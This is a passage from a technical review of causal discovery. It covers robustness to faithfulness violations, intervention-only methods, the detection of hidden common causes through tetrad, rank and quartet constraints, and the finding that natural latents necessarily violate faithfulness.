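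The experiments of Chang and Taskin suggest that joint estimation is robust to violations of faithfulness. Their theorems do not explain this, because they assume that every data set is faithful. They also require every nonzero coefficient, in every order and every data set, to exceed a minimum (the strict form of permutation beta-min), which excludes near-violations. Adding a data set makes this requirement harder to meet, even though it probably makes the method more reliable. In practice, pooling seems to reduce the harm from near-violations, but it requires assuming that the data sets share a common order.

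### Interventions instead of independence tests

Investigators usually run experiments to orient edges that independence tests have already found. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, also use experiments to find the edges. Their interventions are "hard", meaning they cut a variable off from its causes and give it a new value or distribution, as when a gene is knocked out.

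In the window example, where the extra heating exactly offsets the cold air, the method first intervenes on each variable separately. Opening the window changes the heating but not the temperature, and changing the heating changes the temperature. So the window comes first, then the heating, then the temperature. To test whether the window also affects the temperature directly, the method holds the heating fixed and opens the window. The temperature drops by two degrees, so there is a direct effect. The method thus finds all three arrows, although the window and the temperature were independent in the original data.

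In general, the first stage lists every variable that changes after each intervention and adds the indirect effects these changes imply, which gives all the ancestors of each variable. The second stage tests each possible arrow from X to Y by holding Y's other candidate parents fixed and checking whether intervening on X still changes Y.

The method needs an assumption that Mazaheri and colleagues call intervention-immediacy faithfulness. If the arrow from X to Y is the only directed path left between them after fixing some other variables, intervening on X must change the distribution of Y. In a linear model, moving the mean of X by δ then moves the mean of Y by δ times the arrow's coefficient. They prove that every such shift is at least λδ in size exactly when every coefficient is at least λ in absolute value. Cancelling paths therefore cannot violate the condition, which fails only where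 an arrow itself is weak.

For coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the share of models that violate the condition is at most λ times the number of arrows. In the ten-variable graph where one variable affects eight others, which all affect a last one, 15 percent of models violate it at λ = 0.01, compared with an estimated share of over 99.9 percent that violate λ-strong-faithfulness.

Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on 30 random linear models with 10 variables and about 25 arrows, using 1,000 observations without intervention and 1,000 per intervention. They compared it with PC, whose edges they oriented using interventions, and with IGSP, which combines interventions with independence tests. With coefficients between −1 and 1, all the methods made similar numbers of errors when interventions shifted a variable by one standard deviation of the noise. When the shifts were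 ten standard deviations and the new method could fix any number of variables at once, it made about 4 errors, fewer than either alternative.

They also report a test of path cancellation, in which the new method made about 6 errors with shifts of five standard deviations and the others made 15 to 19. But they created the difficulty by drawing every coefficient from between −0.1 and 0.1. Two such arrows in a row have a combined effect of at most 0.01, so they can cancel only a direct effect no larger than that. The other methods probably failed mostly because the arrows were weak. With 1,000 observations, a test at the 5 percent level detects a correlation of 0.05 only about a third of the time, whereas a large intervention multiplies the signal. The new method could also request extra interventions on several variables, which the others did not receive. The lemma is better evidence than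 this experiment that cancellations are harmless.

The method needs many experiments. Ten variables require 10 single interventions and up to 45 tests of possible arrows, some of which involve intervening on nine variables at once. For 20,000 genes, there could be 200 million arrows to test. If an investigator can intervene on only one variable at a time, the method cannot distinguish A → B → C from the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C. Independence tests can then remove some of the surplus arrows. Mazaheri and colleagues condition each of these tests on all the other variables earlier in the order, so the result depends on the arrow's own coefficient. With at most two variables per intervention, combining interventions with these tests produced about half as many errors as the alternatives when the coefficients and the interventions were strong.

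If hard interventions are possible, the method removes near-cancellations in linear models, and only weak arrows remain a problem. Interventions that only nudge a variable leave its causes connected, so paths can still cancel. Parity relations also remain a problem. Setting one switch of the staircase light does not change how often the light is on if the other switch is equally likely to be up or down, so the first stage finds no effect.

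Mazaheri and colleagues also assume that no unobserved variable influences two of the observed ones. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) describes a kind of cancellation that such a variable can cause without any opposing paths. Z may make Y more likely at one value of the unobserved variable and less likely, by the same amount, at another. Y and Z then look independent when averaged over the unobserved variable.

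## Inferring unobserved common causes from observed variables

Most of the methods described so far assume that no unobserved variable influences two of the observed ones. Such a variable creates a dependence between the two that can look like an arrow. Some methods detect these unobserved common causes from the patterns they leave in the observed data.

### Independence patterns alone

Suppose Ann and Bob drive to work along the same road, and each is sometimes late because of a failed alarm clock or heavy traffic. We record whether each alarm failed and whether each person was late, but not the traffic. Each person's lateness is dependent on their own alarm and on the other person's lateness. All other pairs of recorded variables are independent.

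PC keeps three edges, which connect the variables in a row. Ann's alarm and Bob's lateness are independent without conditioning on anything, so Ann's lateness must be a collider between them. By the same reasoning, Bob's lateness is a collider too. The edge between the two latenesses therefore needs an arrowhead at both ends, which no DAG allows. FCI, the relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes, can output such an edge. In its output, the two arrowheads mean that neither lateness causes the other, so something hidden must cause both.

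FCI looks for a graph over the observed variables only. The standard way to get such a graph from a full DAG is the latent projection, which Boeken and colleagues define with two rules:

- Draw X → Y if the DAG has a directed path from X to Y on which every variable in between is hidden.
- Draw X ↔ Y if two such paths lead from one hidden variable to X and to Y.

The projection implies the same independencies among the observed variables as the full DAG, provided that a variable counts as a collider on a path whenever two arrowheads on that path point at it.

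FCI can recover only part of the projection. On the edge between Ann's alarm and her lateness, it puts an arrowhead at the lateness and a circle at the alarm. The circle means the alarm may affect the lateness, or something hidden may affect both. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (Huang et al., 2022) points out that FCI's output often contains many circles and that FCI does not account for how the hidden variables affect each other. FCI also can't determine whether a two-headed edge comes from one hidden variable or several.

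Zhang and Spirtes showed that FCI is uniformly consistent under λ-strong-faithfulness. But hidden causes make this assumption harder to satisfy, because a correlation that runs through a hidden variable is the product of the strengths of two arrows. If a hidden variable in a linear model affects two others with strength 0.3 each, the correlation between those two is 0.09. A test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power needs about 970 observations to detect this correlation. If the hidden variable were recorded, about 85 observations would be enough to detect either arrow.

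The k-Constraint is not enough when there are hidden causes. Zhang and Spirtes note that one could restate it for the edges of a graph over the observed variables. But the coefficients on those edges do not always measure direct effects, so the restated assumption would no longer mean that small correlations indicate small effects.

The typicality theorems of Boeken and colleagues extend to the projection because an extra independence among observed variables is also an extra independence in the full DAG. Every distribution that is unfaithful to the projection is therefore also unfaithful to the DAG, so projecting cannot add exceptions. A cancellation that affects only hidden variables does not harm FCI. However, the theorems cover only conditional independence.

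### Four indicators of one latent variable

Psychologists often use several questions to measure something they can't observe, such as anxiety. If anxiety affects the answers to four questions, every pair of answers remains dependent whichever of the other answers one conditions on. FCI therefore joins every pair with an edge and can't orient any of the edges. Spirtes (2013), in *Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models*, notes that such models rarely imply any independence among the measured variables but often constrain their covariances.

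Let L be the latent variable, and let a, b, c and d be the loadings of the four indicators, which are the coefficients on the arrows from L:

X₁ = aL + ε₁, X₂ = bL + ε₂, X₃ = cL + ε₃, X₄ = dL + ε₄.

The noise terms are independent, and every variable has variance 1. The covariance of two indicators is then the product of their loadings, so cov₁₂ = ab, cov₃₄ = cd, and so on. It follows that

cov₁₂·cov₃₄ = cov₁₃·cov₂₄ = cov₁₄·cov₂₃ = abcd.

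These equalities, called the tetrad constraints, hold for any loadings, and an investigator can test them without observing L. Three indicators would not be enough for such a test, because some set of three loadings will usually reproduce any three positive covariances.

Now suppose that the first two questions have similar wording, which adds a covariance of e between X₁ and X₂. The difference between the first two products becomes

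(ab + e)cd − (ac)(bd) = e·c·d.

The size of the violation therefore depends on the loadings of the other two indicators. The table assumes Gaussian variables and the same test level and power as before.

| All loadings | e | Tetrad difference | Observations needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.19 | fewer than 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.027 | about 1,700 |

With loadings of 0.3 and 200 observations, the test accepts the wrong model more than 80 percent of the time. X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.39, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.09. A single latent with loadings of 0.62, 0.62, 0.14 and 0.14 reproduces all of these except the correlation of X₃ and X₄, for which it implies 0.02. That difference of 0.07 is only about one standard error in a sample of 200. The investigator would conclude that the four questions measure one thing, but that thing would mostly be the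 effect of the similar wording.

PC deletes an arrow when it misses a dependence, whereas a tetrad test that misses a violation leads the investigator to infer a hidden variable with the wrong children. Weak loadings are also common when drawn at random. If c and d are uniform between −1 and 1, their product is below 0.09 in absolute value 31 percent of the time.

Two highly correlated latents can also be mistaken for one. If X₁ and X₂ measure one latent with loadings a and b, X₃ and X₄ measure another with loadings c and d, and the latents have correlation ρ, the tetrad difference is abcd(1 − ρ²). With loadings of 0.8 and ρ = 0.95, this is 0.04, which takes about 1,200 observations to detect.

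Even a clear violation does not reveal its cause. In both examples, cov₁₃·cov₂₄ still equals cov₁₄·cov₂₃, as it would if the extra covariance were between X₃ and X₄. An investigator who finds that only this equality holds cannot use these four variables alone to distinguish the three explanations.

### Rank constraints and rank faithfulness

The covariances of X₁ and X₂ with X₃ and X₄ form a matrix with rows (ac, ad) and (bc, bd). The second row is a multiple of the first, so the matrix has rank 1, which is another way to state a tetrad constraint. If two latents connected the two pairs, the rank would normally be 2.

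In 2010, Sullivant and colleagues proved a general version of this, the trek separation theorem. A trek between two variables is a pair of directed paths that lead to them from a common source. In a linear model, the rank of the covariance matrix between two groups of variables is normally the smallest number of variables, observed or hidden, needed to block every trek between the groups.

Conditional independence is a special case of a rank constraint. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023) show in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* that a set C d-separates A from B exactly when the covariance matrix between A ∪ C and B ∪ C has rank equal to the number of variables in C. Ranks are as informative as independencies when all variables are measured, and can be more informative when some are hidden.

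Inferring a graph from ranks requires an assumption called rank-faithfulness. A distribution is rank-faithful to a DAG if every rank constraint that holds in it also holds in every linear model with that DAG. Spirtes defends this assumption with the usual measure-zero argument, since a low rank means that certain determinants, which are polynomials in the coefficients, are zero. But Spirtes asks whether "almost" violations, with determinants very close to zero, are common. They can occur when correlations between indicators are close to 0 or close to 1. Correlations close to 1 are normal in research on natural latents, where each observed variable nearly determines the latent.

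Spirtes proves that the relations among the latents can be nonlinear, or contain loops, as long as the indicators depend linearly on the latents. A simulation then tested whether nonlinearity makes near-violations worse. It used BuildPureClusters, which uses tetrad tests to group indicators by their latent parent and discards those with other connections. The true model had five latents with five indicators each, plus four extra arrows that interfered with the grouping. Purity is the share of indicators in a reported group that belong together.

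| Nonlinear relations | Groups found, 100 observations | Groups found, 1,000 observations | Purity, 1,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.9 | 4.8 | 0.93 |
| among latents | 4.3 | 4.5 | 0.96 |
| between latents and indicators | 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.87 |

Nonlinearity among the latents did little harm. In the last row, the algorithm found fewer groups as the sample size grew, presumably because larger samples let it reject constraints that hold only approximately. It mostly failed to find groups, but those it did find were still fairly accurate.

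However, Spirtes discarded every data set that contained a correlation below 0.09 or above 0.9, to avoid near-violations that an investigator could detect. Two indicators with loadings of 0.3 have a correlation of 0.09, which is the lower limit. The simulation shows that the method can work when loadings are strong, but not how often real questionnaires have strong loadings.

### Quartet tests for discrete variables

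*Discovering Hidden Variables in Noisy-Or Networks using Quartet Tests* (Jernite, Halpern and Sontag, 2013) uses the full joint distribution of four binary variables, because covariances are not enough for variables of this kind. In the paper's networks, hidden diseases cause observed symptoms. Each disease that is present has some chance of triggering each of its symptoms, independently of the others, and a symptom appears if anything triggers it.

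The distribution of three symptoms isn't enough to determine how many diseases cause them. Jernite and colleagues give an example in which two diseases, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, produce the same distribution as a single disease with a probability of 0.37.

The 16 joint probabilities of four symptoms fit in a table with a row for each combination of the first two symptoms and a column for each combination of the last two. If the two pairs share only one disease, they are independent once we know whether the patient has it. The table is then a sum of two tables of rank 1, one for patients with the disease and one for those without, so its rank is at most 2. If the pairs share more diseases, the rank is almost always higher than 2, which makes the table's third-largest eigenvalue nonzero.

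A finite sample can't establish that an eigenvalue is exactly zero, so Jernite and colleagues assume that whenever the pairs share more than one disease, the third eigenvalue is at least ζ. This threshold plays the same role as λ in strong faithfulness, but it requires larger samples. For small ζ, their bound on the required sample size grows as 1/ζ⁸, so halving ζ multiplies the bound by 256. They report reasonable results with far fewer observations than the bound requires.

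They also examined a medical network with 570 diseases, assuming that all quartet tests gave correct answers. The method discovered 566 from symptoms alone. It found 469 of these directly, because each had four symptoms, no two of which shared another disease. It found the other 97 by subtracting the influence of diseases it had already identified, in up to three rounds. Each round adds estimation error, so the sample size bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The four diseases it missed formed two pairs with almost identical symptoms.

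### Hierarchies of latent variables

Latents can have latent causes of their own. Anxiety and depression, for example, might both depend on a more general tendency that no question measures directly. Huang and colleagues recover such hierarchies in linear models where only the variables at the bottom are observed. Their algorithm works upwards:

1. Find groups of measured variables whose covariance matrix with all the others has an unexpectedly low rank.
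2. Add latent parents for each group, as many as the rank.
3. Treat these latents as variables, with their measured descendants as stand-ins, and search for groups among them.
4. When no more groups turn up, correct wrong groupings and test which latents affect each other.

To find a set of k latents, the algorithm needs at least k + 1 variables with no other parents, and another k + 1 neighbours. For one latent, this makes four variables, as in the tetrad. Earlier rank methods required three measured children for every latent.

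In simulations by Huang and colleagues with Gaussian noise and hierarchical graphs, the algorithm correctly identified 70 percent of the groups of measured variables from 2,000 observations and 86 percent from 10,000. When groups of latent variables were included, these figures fell to 60 and 73 percent. Part of the drop may occur because a mistake in grouping the measured variables gives the algorithm the wrong stand-ins for latent variables at the next level. Weak loadings were rare in these simulations because every coefficient was drawn from between 0.5 and 5 in absolute value.

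Dong and colleagues extended the approach to graphs in which observed variables can affect each other and latent variables. The table gives each method's F1 score for 10,000 observations. A score of 1 means the method reported exactly the right edges.

| Graph | Edges scored | Rank method | PC | FCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general | all | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| tree-like | all | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
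| tree-like | between observed variables | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The first two rows are unfair to PC and FCI, which can't report edges to latent variables. The last row is a fairer comparison, and the rank method performs clearly better there too. For general graphs, the rank method's score over all edges was 0.66 with 2,000 observations.

More recent methods relax only some of these assumptions. *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (2024) allows nonlinear relations. It replaces the covariance matrix with a matrix of partial derivatives, whose rank gives the size of the smallest set of latents that separates two groups of measured variables. This result still requires differentiable relations and a form of faithfulness. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) uses scores instead of tests but still restricts the graph. Its condition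 for linear hierarchies requires every latent to belong to a group with enough children and neighbours, and rules out triangles.

Time series can provide the extra measurements these conditions require. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) shows that 2L + 1 adjacent observations, or seven for three layers, can identify L layers of latent variables as a block. Separating the variables within the block requires further assumptions, including sparse connections between layers.

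If the investigator only wants the graph of the observed variables, a few hidden causes are easier to handle. Yu and Honorio (2026), in *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders*, split the inverse covariance matrix of a linear model into two parts. A sparse part reflects direct dependencies, and a low-rank part reflects the combined influence of the hidden causes. With p observed variables, r hidden causes and s arrows, their method recovers the directed graph from a sample of order

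max(s log p, rp).

If we ignore the constant, 100 variables with 200 arrows and 5 hidden causes would require about 900 observations. The second term grows in proportion to p, so this method, unlike PC on sparse graphs, has no guarantee when there are far more variables than observations.

### What perfect data leave undetermined

Even if an investigator knew every rank exactly, some directions would remain unknown. If poor sleep causes depression, and depression causes three other symptoms, the tetrad constraints on the four symptoms are the same as if depression caused them all. Huang and colleagues exclude the first possibility by assuming that measured variables never affect latents. They also prove that reversing arrows can put any latent at the top of the hierarchy found in their first stage without changing any of the ranks the search uses. The ranks can determine the directions only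 of arrows that form colliders and of arrows whose directions follow from those.

The number of latents can also be ambiguous. A latent that only passes one latent's influence on to another does not affect the ranks, so the algorithm merges it with its parent. A latent with too few children or neighbours can be undetectable. Dong and colleagues give an example in which a graph without any latents implies the same ranks.

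If several latents have exactly the same neighbours, the ranks can show how many there are but can't separate them. For example, one could replace two independent latents with their sum and their difference, suitably rescaled, and get the same covariances. It is also impossible to tell whether each of these latents affects all the variables in the group or only some of them.

In Gaussian models, the covariances contain all the available information, so no other method could resolve these ambiguities without further assumptions or different data. Non-Gaussian noise helps because statistics beyond the covariances then carry additional information. *Causal Discovery for Linear DAGs with Dependent Latent Variables via Higher-order Cumulants* (2025) uses these statistics to identify the directions of arrows between latents in linear models. For the observed variables, it determines only which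 are ancestors of which, not the exact arrows.

Data from changing conditions can help identify latent variables even when the noise is Gaussian. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review, describes a result for latents that follow a linear Gaussian model whose coefficients and noise vary with an observed context. The latents can be recovered up to their order and scale, even if an unknown nonlinear function turns them into the observed data. This requires rich enough variation and a reference condition in which the latents do not affect each other.

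## From 2023: natural latents and why they violate faithfulness

Two investigators can predict the same observations equally well but explain them with different hidden variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one investigator can be sure that the other's hidden variables contain the same information as their own. Their answer, which they have been developing online since 2023, relies on conditional independence and DAGs, but it singles out latent variables that no DAG can represent faithfully.

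### Alice's latent and Bob's latent

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observed variables, X₁ and X₂. The models give the observations the same probabilities but use different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, as long as that latent fully explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's latent Λ also fully explains this dependence, a condition they call mediation. They show that she then has the guarantee exactly when Λ meets a second condition, redundancy.

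- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. This implies nothing about causal direction. The approximation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). With two observed variables, it equals the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observed variable determines Λ on its own. The approximation error for Xⱼ is the entropy H(Λ | Xⱼ), the average number of bits needed to specify Λ once Xⱼ is known.

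A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. One can estimate the temperature accurately from either of two separate chunks of the gas, and the chunks' detailed states are nearly independent given the temperature.

Redundancy depends on how one divides the data. A single roll of a biased die gives little information about the bias, so the bias is not redundant over individual rolls. But in a set of 1,000 rolls, the first 500 give a good estimate of the bias, and so do the last 500. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend treating the two halves as the observed variables.

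Alice needs redundancy because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, since X₂ provides no further information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

### A mediator determines any redundant latent

The other half of the result is a theorem about two latents. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same observed variables, then Λ determines Λ′. With approximation errors, the bound is

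H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the larger redundancy error of Λ′. Intuitively, both observed variables contain Λ′, and they can share information only through Λ, so Λ must contain Λ′ too.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but for two observed variables a few lines of algebra are enough. The entropy H(Λ′ | Λ) is the information that X₁ gives about Λ′ once Λ is known, plus whatever uncertainty remains after that:

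H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁).

The last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₁). For the other term, adding X₂ to Λ′ can only increase the information about X₁, so

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂).

The first term on the right is the mediation error of Λ. The second is at most H(Λ′ | X₂), because no variable can give more information about Λ′ than the uncertainty that remains once X₂ is known. Adding up the terms gives a bound equal to the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

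In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The prior on the bias is uniform between 0 and 1. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median. Most of this uncertainty comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, where the two medians can easily differ.

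The theorem then bounds the entropy of the median given the bias by 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since one of the two redundancy errors is zero, the bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits. The actual entropy is about 0.04 bits, so the tighter bound is fairly close.

The median is redundant, but it is not a natural latent, because the two batches share almost 4 bits of information and the median accounts for only about one of them.

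### What it means to satisfy a graph

Wentworth and Lorell write their conditions as DAGs. A distribution satisfies a DAG if it factorizes along the arrows, which requires only the Markov property. They stress that the graph "does not assert that the factorization is minimal". For example, if X₁, X₂ and Λ are mutually independent, their distribution satisfies every DAG over the three variables.

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* explains that this reverses the usual procedure, in which a graph and a set of conditional probabilities define a distribution. Here, the distribution is given first, and each graph represents one fact about it. The same distribution can therefore satisfy several graphs with different missing arrows.

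Wentworth and Lorell's graph for redundancy, Λ ← Xⱼ → Λ, violates faithfulness. It contains two copies of the same variable, which can be independent given Xⱼ only if Xⱼ determines Λ. Because an arrow joins Xⱼ to each copy of Λ, faithfulness requires Xⱼ and either copy to be dependent given the other copy. But once one copy is known, the other cannot vary, so it is independent of Xⱼ.

### Three independencies that no DAG can represent

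Wentworth and Lorell's paper does not discuss faithfulness. The argument in this part is a derivation from their definitions, not one of their results.

Let Λ be a fair coin flip, and let N₁ and N₂ be two more fair coin flips, all independent. The observed variables are

X₁ = (Λ, N₁), X₂ = (Λ, N₂).

Λ is an exact natural latent. Each observed variable contains it, and nothing else connects them. Every pair of variables among Λ, X₁ and X₂ shares one bit of information, but each pair is independent given the third variable:

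- X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, by mediation.
- Λ and X₁ are independent given X₂, because X₂ already determines Λ.
- Λ and X₂ are independent given X₁, for the same reason.

In a faithful DAG over these variables, any two variables joined by an arrow would be dependent given any set of the others. None of the three pairs is, so the DAG could have no arrows. But a DAG with no arrows implies that all three variables are independent, which is false. So no DAG is both Markov and faithful to this distribution.

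The argument doesn't depend on the coins. If Λ is any exact natural latent that is not constant, both observed variables determine it, so all three pairs are dependent, and the three conditional independencies hold as before. **Every exact natural latent that carries any information violates faithfulness.**

Adding more variables to the graph does not help. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this kind of conflict in which X is a list of measurements, Y is their mean, and Z is the mean plus independent noise. Z is independent of X given Y, and of Y given X, but not of X and Y together. D-separation cannot produce this pattern because it obeys the intersection axiom. If a graph separates Z from X given Y, and Z from Y given X, it must also separate Z from X and Y together.

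Natural latents also violate the intersection axiom, because X₁ is independent of X₂ given Λ and of Λ given X₂, but not of X₂ and Λ jointly. D-separation satisfies this axiom in graphs of any size, so no larger DAG can be faithful either, even with more hidden variables.

Probability distributions obey the axiom too if every combination of values has positive probability. The two independencies imply that

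P(X₁ | X₂) = P(X₁ | X₂, Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)

for every combination of X₂ and Λ that can occur. If all combinations can occur, the left side cannot vary with X₂, because the right side doesn't mention X₂. X₁ would then be independent of X₂. The coin example avoids this because the first part of X₂ is never 0 when Λ is 1. An exact natural latent with any content therefore needs some combinations to be impossible.

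### What the search algorithms return

Given a perfect table of independencies for Λ, X₁ and X₂, PC keeps all three edges in the first round because every pair is dependent. In the second round, it conditions on one neighbour at a time.

The original PC algorithm updates its lists of neighbours as it goes. It deletes the first two edges it tests. When it reaches the third, neither end has another neighbour to condition on, so that edge survives. Which edge remains therefore depends on the order of the tests. If the edge between X₁ and X₂ comes last, Λ has no edges in the output, although it accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ share.

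An order-independent version of PC fixes the neighbour lists at the start of each round. It deletes all three edges and returns an empty graph.

A search for the sparsest DAG that satisfies the Markov property does better, but it ends in a tie. The distribution satisfies three graphs with two edges each:

X₁ – Λ – X₂, Λ – X₁ – X₂, X₁ – X₂ – Λ.

The edges can point in any direction that does not make the middle variable a collider. The first graph expresses mediation, and the other two express the part of redundancy that concerns independence. A natural latent satisfies all three, so the table of independencies does not identify Λ as the middle variable.

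The sparsest permutation algorithm would not even find these graphs. With the order Λ, X₁, X₂, it draws an arrow from Λ to X₁ but none to X₂, because once either Λ or X₁ is known, the other doesn't help predict X₂. The resulting graph wrongly implies that X₂ is independent of both. The algorithm is guaranteed to produce graphs that satisfy the Markov property only under the intersection axiom, which fails here.

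### Noisy copies

Exact natural latents are as rare as exact cancellations. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calls them measure-zero objects, so they would be among the negligible exceptions to the typicality theorems. The practical question is how close approximate natural latents come to violating faithfulness.

Let Λ again be a fair coin flip, but let X₁ and X₂ now be copies of it, each flipped independently with some small probability. The true graph is X₁ ← Λ → X₂, and the distribution is faithful to it for any flip probability strictly between 0 and 1/2. Mediation still holds exactly, and redundancy holds approximately.

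| Flip rate | Information between Λ and X₁, in bits | The same, given X₂ | Gaussian partial correlation with the same conditional information | Observations for an 80 percent chance that X₂ is flipped at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 16 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 160 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 1,600 |
| 0.01% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 16,000 |

As the copies improve, the dependence between Λ and X₁ grows stronger, but their dependence given X₂ almost disappears. PC needs to detect this conditional dependence to keep the edge. If X₂ is never flipped in a sample, it equals Λ in every row. Λ then doesn't vary once X₂ is known, so no test on that sample can find a dependence between Λ and X₁ given X₂. At a flip rate of 0.1 percent, this happens in 37 percent of samples of 1,000 observations.

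The same holds for any approximate natural latent. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* uses the inequality

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ H(Λ | X₂),

which means that if X₂ nearly determines Λ, it also makes Λ nearly independent of everything else. The right side is a redundancy error. Faithfulness-based guarantees need a minimum on the left side, while redundancy imposes a maximum. Reducing the redundancy error therefore brings the distribution closer to a violation.

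How much this matters depends on the tolerance. The error of 0.058 bits in the coin example corresponds to a Gaussian partial correlation of about 0.28, which an ordinary test detects with about 100 observations. A natural latent with errors that large is not much of a problem for PC, but one with errors of a thousandth of a bit is a problem unless the sample is very large.

λ-strong-faithfulness gives no warning of this if one applies it to the binary variables directly. Their actual partial correlation, between Λ and X₁ given X₂, is between 0.62 and 0.71 in every row of the table. Partial correlation measures the remaining variation relative to its own size, so it stays high even when hardly any variation remains. The model in the last row satisfies λ-strong-faithfulness with λ = 0.6, yet most samples of 5,000 observations contain no evidence of the dependence. For variables that nearly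 determine each other, conditional mutual information is the better measure.

### Gaussian variables

Two Gaussian variables never come close to this kind of violation, because they have no natural latent with small errors. If X₁ and X₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, a Gaussian latent that has a correlation of √ρ with each of them satisfies mediation exactly. The partial correlation of Λ and X₁ given X₂ is then

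√(ρ / (1 + ρ)).

This rises towards 0.71 as ρ approaches 1, so the conditional information approaches half a bit. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* shows that no other exact mediator does better on both observed variables. Even if the two variables are almost identical, the second provides about half a bit of information about the latent that the first does not.

Allowing some mediation error makes smaller redundancy errors possible. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives the whole trade-off, using conditional mutual information to measure redundancy errors. When ρ is close to 1, the two kinds of error cannot both be below about 0.21 bits, and each pair of variables still has an easily detected partial correlation of 0.5 given the third. The entropy that Wentworth and Lorell use is at least as large as the conditional mutual information, so the same lower limit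 applies to their definition.

The bias of a die behaves in much the same way. A second run of rolls doubles the sample, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. The temperature of a gas presumably has the same limit if the estimates from the two chunks have roughly Gaussian errors. Half a bit may be small compared with the total information the chunks share, but it does not shrink as the estimates improve.

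The conflict with faithfulness is therefore strongest for latents that take distinct values and can almost always be identified from the observations, such as which of two species an animal belongs to. It is weaker for continuous quantities, because their last digits are always uncertain.

### Representing determinism directly

If the problem is that DAGs cannot represent deterministic relations, one could use a different kind of model. D-separation (with a capital D) is not enough, because it handles only variables that are functions of their parents, whereas in X₁ ← Λ → X₂ the latent is a function of each of its children. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it doesn't cover their example of the mean either.

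Garrabrant and colleagues propose factored space models instead. In these models, the background factors are independent, and every other variable is a function of them. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that it depends on, allowing for any dependence that conditioning creates between factors. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent in every distribution where the factors are independent.

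In the coin example, the factors are Λ, N₁ and N₂. X₁ and X₂ both depend on Λ, so their histories overlap. Given Λ, the history of X₁ is only N₁ and the history of X₂ is only N₂, so X₁ and X₂ are structurally independent. Given X₂, Λ is fixed, so its history is empty and Λ is structurally independent of X₁. The model thus represents all three conditional independencies and all three dependencies, which no DAG can do.

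The problem returns when the copies are noisy. The factors are then Λ and the two random flips. Conditioning on X₂ makes Λ and the second flip dependent, so the histories of Λ and X₁ given X₂ both contain these two factors. The histories overlap at every flip rate above zero, although at 0.1 percent the dependence between Λ and X₁ given X₂ is only 0.009 bits. A factored space model can represent exact determinism, but an investigator inferring the model from data still faces near-violations.

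Condensation, a related theory by Sam Eisenstat, allows many latents at once, each shared by a group of observed variables. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that a perfect condensation requires every latent to be a function of any single observed variable in its group. For any two observed variables, the latents they share then form an exact natural latent. A perfect condensation therefore also violates faithfulness, unless the observed variables share nothing. The summary uses graphs as Wentworth and Lorell do, and notes that a distribution can satisfy a graph and still have independencies that the graph doesn't imply.

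### Checking a proposed latent

The theorem that a mediator determines any redundant latent still holds. Its proof uses only the mediation and redundancy errors and requires no assumption about which other dependencies exist or how strong they are. An investigator can therefore estimate the errors of a proposed latent and apply the bound without inferring a graph.

Weak dependencies are harmless here because the theorem only needs the errors to be small. PC has to classify a dependence of 0.001 bits as zero or nonzero, and it wrongly deletes an edge if it classifies the dependence as zero. In the theorem, an error of 0.001 bits instead of zero changes the bound by at most 0.002 bits.

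A finite sample can show that a redundancy error is small, at least for a simple latent. If Λ is a single bit and X₁ predicts it correctly in all of 1,000 observations, the true error rate is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The entropy H(Λ | X₁) is therefore below about 0.03 bits. Mediation is harder to check if X₁ and X₂ have many possible values, because the sample can miss the combinations of values that would show a dependence.

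Large latents are also harder, because a rare failure can add many bits to the error. If Λ consists of a million random bits and X₁ carries no information about it in 0.3 percent of cases, the redundancy error is about 3,000 bits.

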